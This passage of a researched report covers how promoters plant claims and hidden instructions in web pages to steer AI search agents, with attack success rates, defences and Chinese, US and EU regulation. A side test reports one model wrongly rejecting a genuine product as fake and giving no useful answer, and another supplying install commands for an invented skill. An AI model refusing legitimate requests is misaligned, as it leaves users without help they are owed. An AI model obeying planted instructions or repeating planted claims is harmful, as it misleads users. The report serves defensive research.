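More than 98% of the comments the filter removed would be genuine, many of them from people who had mentioned a brand they liked.

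Another option is to have a language model judge each passage. Zhang and colleagues estimated how many extra model calls this would take, but not how accurate it would be. Screening only user-generated pages would increase an agent's model calls by 7 to 11%, and screening every page would increase them by 33 to 61%. A small classifier built for the purpose would need less computation. But Zhang and colleagues know of no labelled collection of planted and genuine comments to train it on, and it would always lag behind new methods of promotion.

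Zhang and colleagues also checked whether manipulation is visible in the finished report. Each manipulated report was more similar to the one the same agent wrote for the same question without planted text than clean reports on different questions about the same topic were to each other. They concluded that this type of filtering is ineffective. But the comparison makes the manipulated reports look more normal than it should, because two answers to the same question naturally resemble each other. Pairs of clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline. Even so, a filter in ordinary use would have no clean version to compare with.

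### Resisting instructions

To defend specifically against injections, developers mark which parts of the context come from outside and train models not to obey commands found there. The markers don't guarantee that models will ignore injections, but models obeyed fewer of them when they received a page with its structure intact than when they received it as plain text.

AI companies often publish injection-resistance rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These rates generally measure how often a model avoids carrying out an instruction planted in outside text. A false claim planted in the same text contains no instruction, so a model can do very well on such a test and still repeat the claim.

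The SearchGEO results in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* show that a model can resist hidden instructions and still endorse false claims. Eleven of the 13 models obeyed none of the 44 hidden instructions they received. When false claims came from sources that cited one another, nine of those eleven endorsed more than a fifth of them. One of the nine, Gemini 3.1 Pro, endorsed 50% of these claims and 52% of those that separate sources appeared to agree on.

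A model can learn to ignore commands in web pages without knowing anything about the pages' subject, but it needs to know something about the subject to recognise a false date. The SearchGEO paper argues that safety training mostly protects models against injected instructions but not against false evidence.

A model that obeyed none of the 44 injected instructions in a test could still obey as many as about 7% of similar ones. Even much lower rates matter for a popular assistant. If a million answers drew on pages with injections and the model obeyed the injections in 0.1% of cases, 1,000 answers would change.

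Some models resist planted claims, and within a family the larger model usually did better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed none of the claims in SearchGEO, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was manipulated in 12.5% of cases. The rate was 9.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 20.1% for V4 Flash, and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 6.4% for the smaller GPT-5.4-nano. The researchers warn that customers who choose a cheaper model may get a less safe one without knowing it. Size was a poor guide between companies, however, since GPT-5.4-mini did far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

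### A defensive prompt and a different setup

An operator who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. SearchGEO tested a defensive prompt based on guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice. The prompt included instructions to examine sources, check claims against one another and watch for signs of injection. SearchGEO also tested the models in a near-default configuration of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that adds its own instructions and tools to a model.

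| Model | No defence | Defensive prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The figures are attack success rates across all six manipulations. The prompt reduced successful attacks on every model, by about two-thirds on MiniMax M2.7 but only about a fifth on Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model.

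OpenClaw's effect on Gemini 3 Flash looks small in the table because two opposite effects partly cancelled out. With OpenClaw, pages with false authority manipulated the model in 26 of 44 cases (59%), up from 12 (27%). Successes across all manipulations rose by only seven, so the other five manipulations together must have succeeded in seven fewer cases. For the other two models, OpenClaw reduced the success rate of false authority by 9 to 11 percentage points.

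The researchers didn't isolate which part of OpenClaw caused the difference. But the result means developers can't assume a setup that protects one model will protect another, so they have to test each combination. It also limits what a company's tests of its own model can show about other companies' products, which run the same model with different software around it.

### When a model rejects too much

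A model could avoid every planted claim by recommending nothing, but then it would give no useful recommendations either. SearchGEO checked for this problem in a side test on skills, which are add-ons that let an AI agent do new jobs such as booking travel or running payroll. A bad recommendation is more dangerous here because the answer may include a command that installs the skill. The researchers gave ten high-stakes requests about OpenClaw skills to the two models that had best resisted manipulation in the main test. Each model answered each request once with ordinary search results and once with three planted pages that recommended an invented skill.

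| Search results | Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Ordinary | Gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Planted | Endorsed the invented skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

OpenClaw is a real product, so Claude's eight rejections were errors. GPT-5.4-mini made the opposite mistake by supplying the exact installation command for the invented skill all ten times. Across 18 cases involving OpenClaw and two similar systems, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 invented skills, GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none.

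Claude rejected nothing in three ordinary requests about Hermes Agent, another of the systems, or in eight about other developer tools. When the researchers rewrote four OpenClaw requests so that the skill would only read information, for example by reporting flight prices instead of booking a flight, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still gave no useful answer to three of the four. It seems to have responded partly to the danger of the action and partly to something about OpenClaw itself.

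With only ten requests, the true rejection rate for similar requests could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The test still shows why a low attack success rate isn't enough to call a model reliable. SearchGEO measured false rejections only in this side test, so it's unknown whether the defensive prompt also made models reject more genuine products.

Whether it is worse to accept planted content or reject genuine content depends on how common planted content is and how much harm it does. Suppose 10,000 people ask about add-ons, and 1% of them have planted pages for a fake one in their search results. A model that accepts every page would mislead those 100 people. A model that rejects every planted page but also rejects 80% of genuine add-ons would wrongly turn away 7,920 of the other 9,900. For the second model to be the better choice, installing a fake add-on would have to be about 80 times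 as harmful as missing a genuine one. That is plausible for software that can empty a bank account, but not for a lunch recommendation.

### Are the sources independent?

The most persuasive planted claims in SearchGEO were backed by several sources, so a defence could check whether those sources are independent. SearchGEO recommends this check, along with recording where each piece of evidence came from and tracing citations back to their origin, but it does not build or test such a system.

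Earlier experiments suggest that telling a model which sources are copies could reduce manipulation if that information were available. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the false claims it saw in three identical news reports, but none when a note identified the reports as reprints. However, copied web pages seldom identify the original.

Telling a model to account for copied reports can also backfire. When researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source only once, both models discarded reports that contained new information.

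Requiring corroboration excludes more true claims where sources are scarce. In the earlier example of the café's award, other pages mentioned only 10% of genuine awards in a town like Tarnwick. An assistant that required a second source would reject the invented award along with 90% of the real ones. The assistant also has to check its sources for every question, while a manipulator can publish a few connected pages once.

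### Warnings, labels and corrections

An assistant that can't determine whether a claim is true can still tell the user it is unsure. In the New York University Abu Dhabi experiment, only about a quarter of the answers that used planted content expressed doubt about it. Such warnings may not be enough, since telling people that a writing assistant was biased did not reduce its effect on their attitudes.

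Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, propose that assistants label an answer as commercially influenced when a source behind it has a clear commercial tie, such as a sponsorship tag or a link that earns its owner a commission. They argue that better filters can't replace such labels, because much paid promotion is accurate and wouldn't be caught by checking for false claims.

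Wen and colleagues also address the objection that labels would be unreliable and would make people distrust accurate information. They propose labeling only unambiguous cases, explaining that a commercial tie doesn't make a claim wrong, and testing the wording on users first. This reduces false alarms, but the clearest signals come from publishers who already disclose their interests, and a company that poses as a satisfied customer adds no sponsorship tag. Wen and colleagues warn that hidden promotion can outcompete open promotion, and a label that mostly marks honest advertisers could add to that advantage.

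They would also let users see why an assistant chose its sources and what different sources would have supported. Few people may look, since Google users clicked a source in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits.

Correction is the last step, and it takes more than deleting the original page. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026), in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* ("Clarifying the line between GEO 'optimisation' and 'poisoning'"), point out that reposts and stored copies can keep a false claim in circulation. Notes in an assistant's memory can also preserve the claim until each user removes them. The two competition-law scholars, from Nankai University in Tianjin, would judge a correction by asking the assistant repeatedly over time, because one answer without the false claim is little evidence that the correction worked.

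### Where does promotion become manipulation?

Each of these defences needs some definition of what to stop, and much GEO is ordinary publicity. Google's own guide to optimising websites for its AI features stresses useful, original content (Google, 2026). Wen and colleagues observe that honest and malicious promoters both want to appear in the answer. Honest promoters keep to what is true and verifiable, while malicious ones fabricate statistics and endorsements or plant instructions.

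In *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, Ge (2026) suggests four tests: truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. A café that publishes its correct opening hours passes all four. A café owner who poses as a customer to praise the scones fails the transparency test, even if the praise is accurate.

The hardest cases involve statements that are individually true. Chen and Zhu describe a company that has a contractor publish selected facts about the company in bulk until assistants reach a one-sided conclusion. They don't think repetition alone is unlawful. A regulator would have to show that the campaign as a whole misled people, and it is difficult to connect the campaign to particular answers when those answers vary.

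### China's response

China had no rules specifically for GEO when the state broadcaster exposed the trade in March 2026, according to Cheng. It did have laws against false advertising and unfair competition, and Chen and Zhu argue that the difficulty is applying them to new methods.

China's Ministry of State Security warned that the practice could endanger national security, in an undated notice carried by Huanqiu's *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!* ("Polluted data, manipulated rankings: the AI you trust may have been 'poisoned'"). Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) describes a four-month campaign against harmful AI content that the internet regulator began at the end of April. The campaign targeted much more than GEO, including disinformation and distorted versions of literary classics.

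Regulators have also fined GEO companies. IT Home's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) ("Shenzhen GEO provider fined 50,000 yuan over 'false advertising' planted in AI") reports that the market regulator fined a small Shenzhen firm 50,000 yuan for posting invented industry scores on several social platforms. In June, a Beijing district regulator fined another provider the same amount for publishing made-up figures on its own website, including a 49% market share.

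The Shenzhen regulator treated the invented scores as false advertising. Chen and Zhu explain that this doesn't require proof that an assistant repeated the claim or that a customer believed it. The Beijing regulator instead found that the false figures had disrupted the normal operation of AI search products. That is harder to establish, and in their view an assistant citing false information doesn't by itself amount to disruption.

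A fine of 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) is unlikely to deter a successful seller, because one client pays that much for three months of the investor service that Caixin described. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) ("The information contest behind an AI recommendation") found in June that the trade had never stopped and that the exposé had made it better known. Sellers who had once offered to influence a model's answers now called the service "source management."

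According to *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026), China now also has voluntary GEO standards that cover manipulation and sellers' visibility measurements, contracts and prices. Voluntary standards can help clients choose an honest seller, but they do little to stop clients from deliberately hiring a dishonest one.

### Duties in the United States and Europe

American consumer protection rules require clear labels on paid advertisements. Wen and colleagues argue that GEO avoids this requirement because the promotion reaches the user as evidence inside an answer rather than as an advertisement. They want policymakers to extend the rules to assistants and specify that undisclosed commercial influence in an answer can count as deceptive marketing.

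Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires national sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can develop and test AI systems. Sandboxes could host tests of planted content, but the article doesn't require an assistant to check its sources. Google may penalise pages that a third party places on a well-known site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking, but for users in the European Economic Area, it instead lets those pages rank separately on their own merits.

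Any such duty would need an outside check on compliance. Wen and colleagues propose asking assistants a fixed set of questions every day for two weeks, then weekly, and recording the answers and citations. They estimate the cost at $50 to $300. Each question would need several wordings because, in a small test with 30 questions, rephrasing always changed which websites Gemini models cited.

These audits would use the models that companies offer to developers, which can behave differently from the public products. Testing AI Overviews directly is harder because Google's spam policy also forbids automated queries to its search engine without permission.
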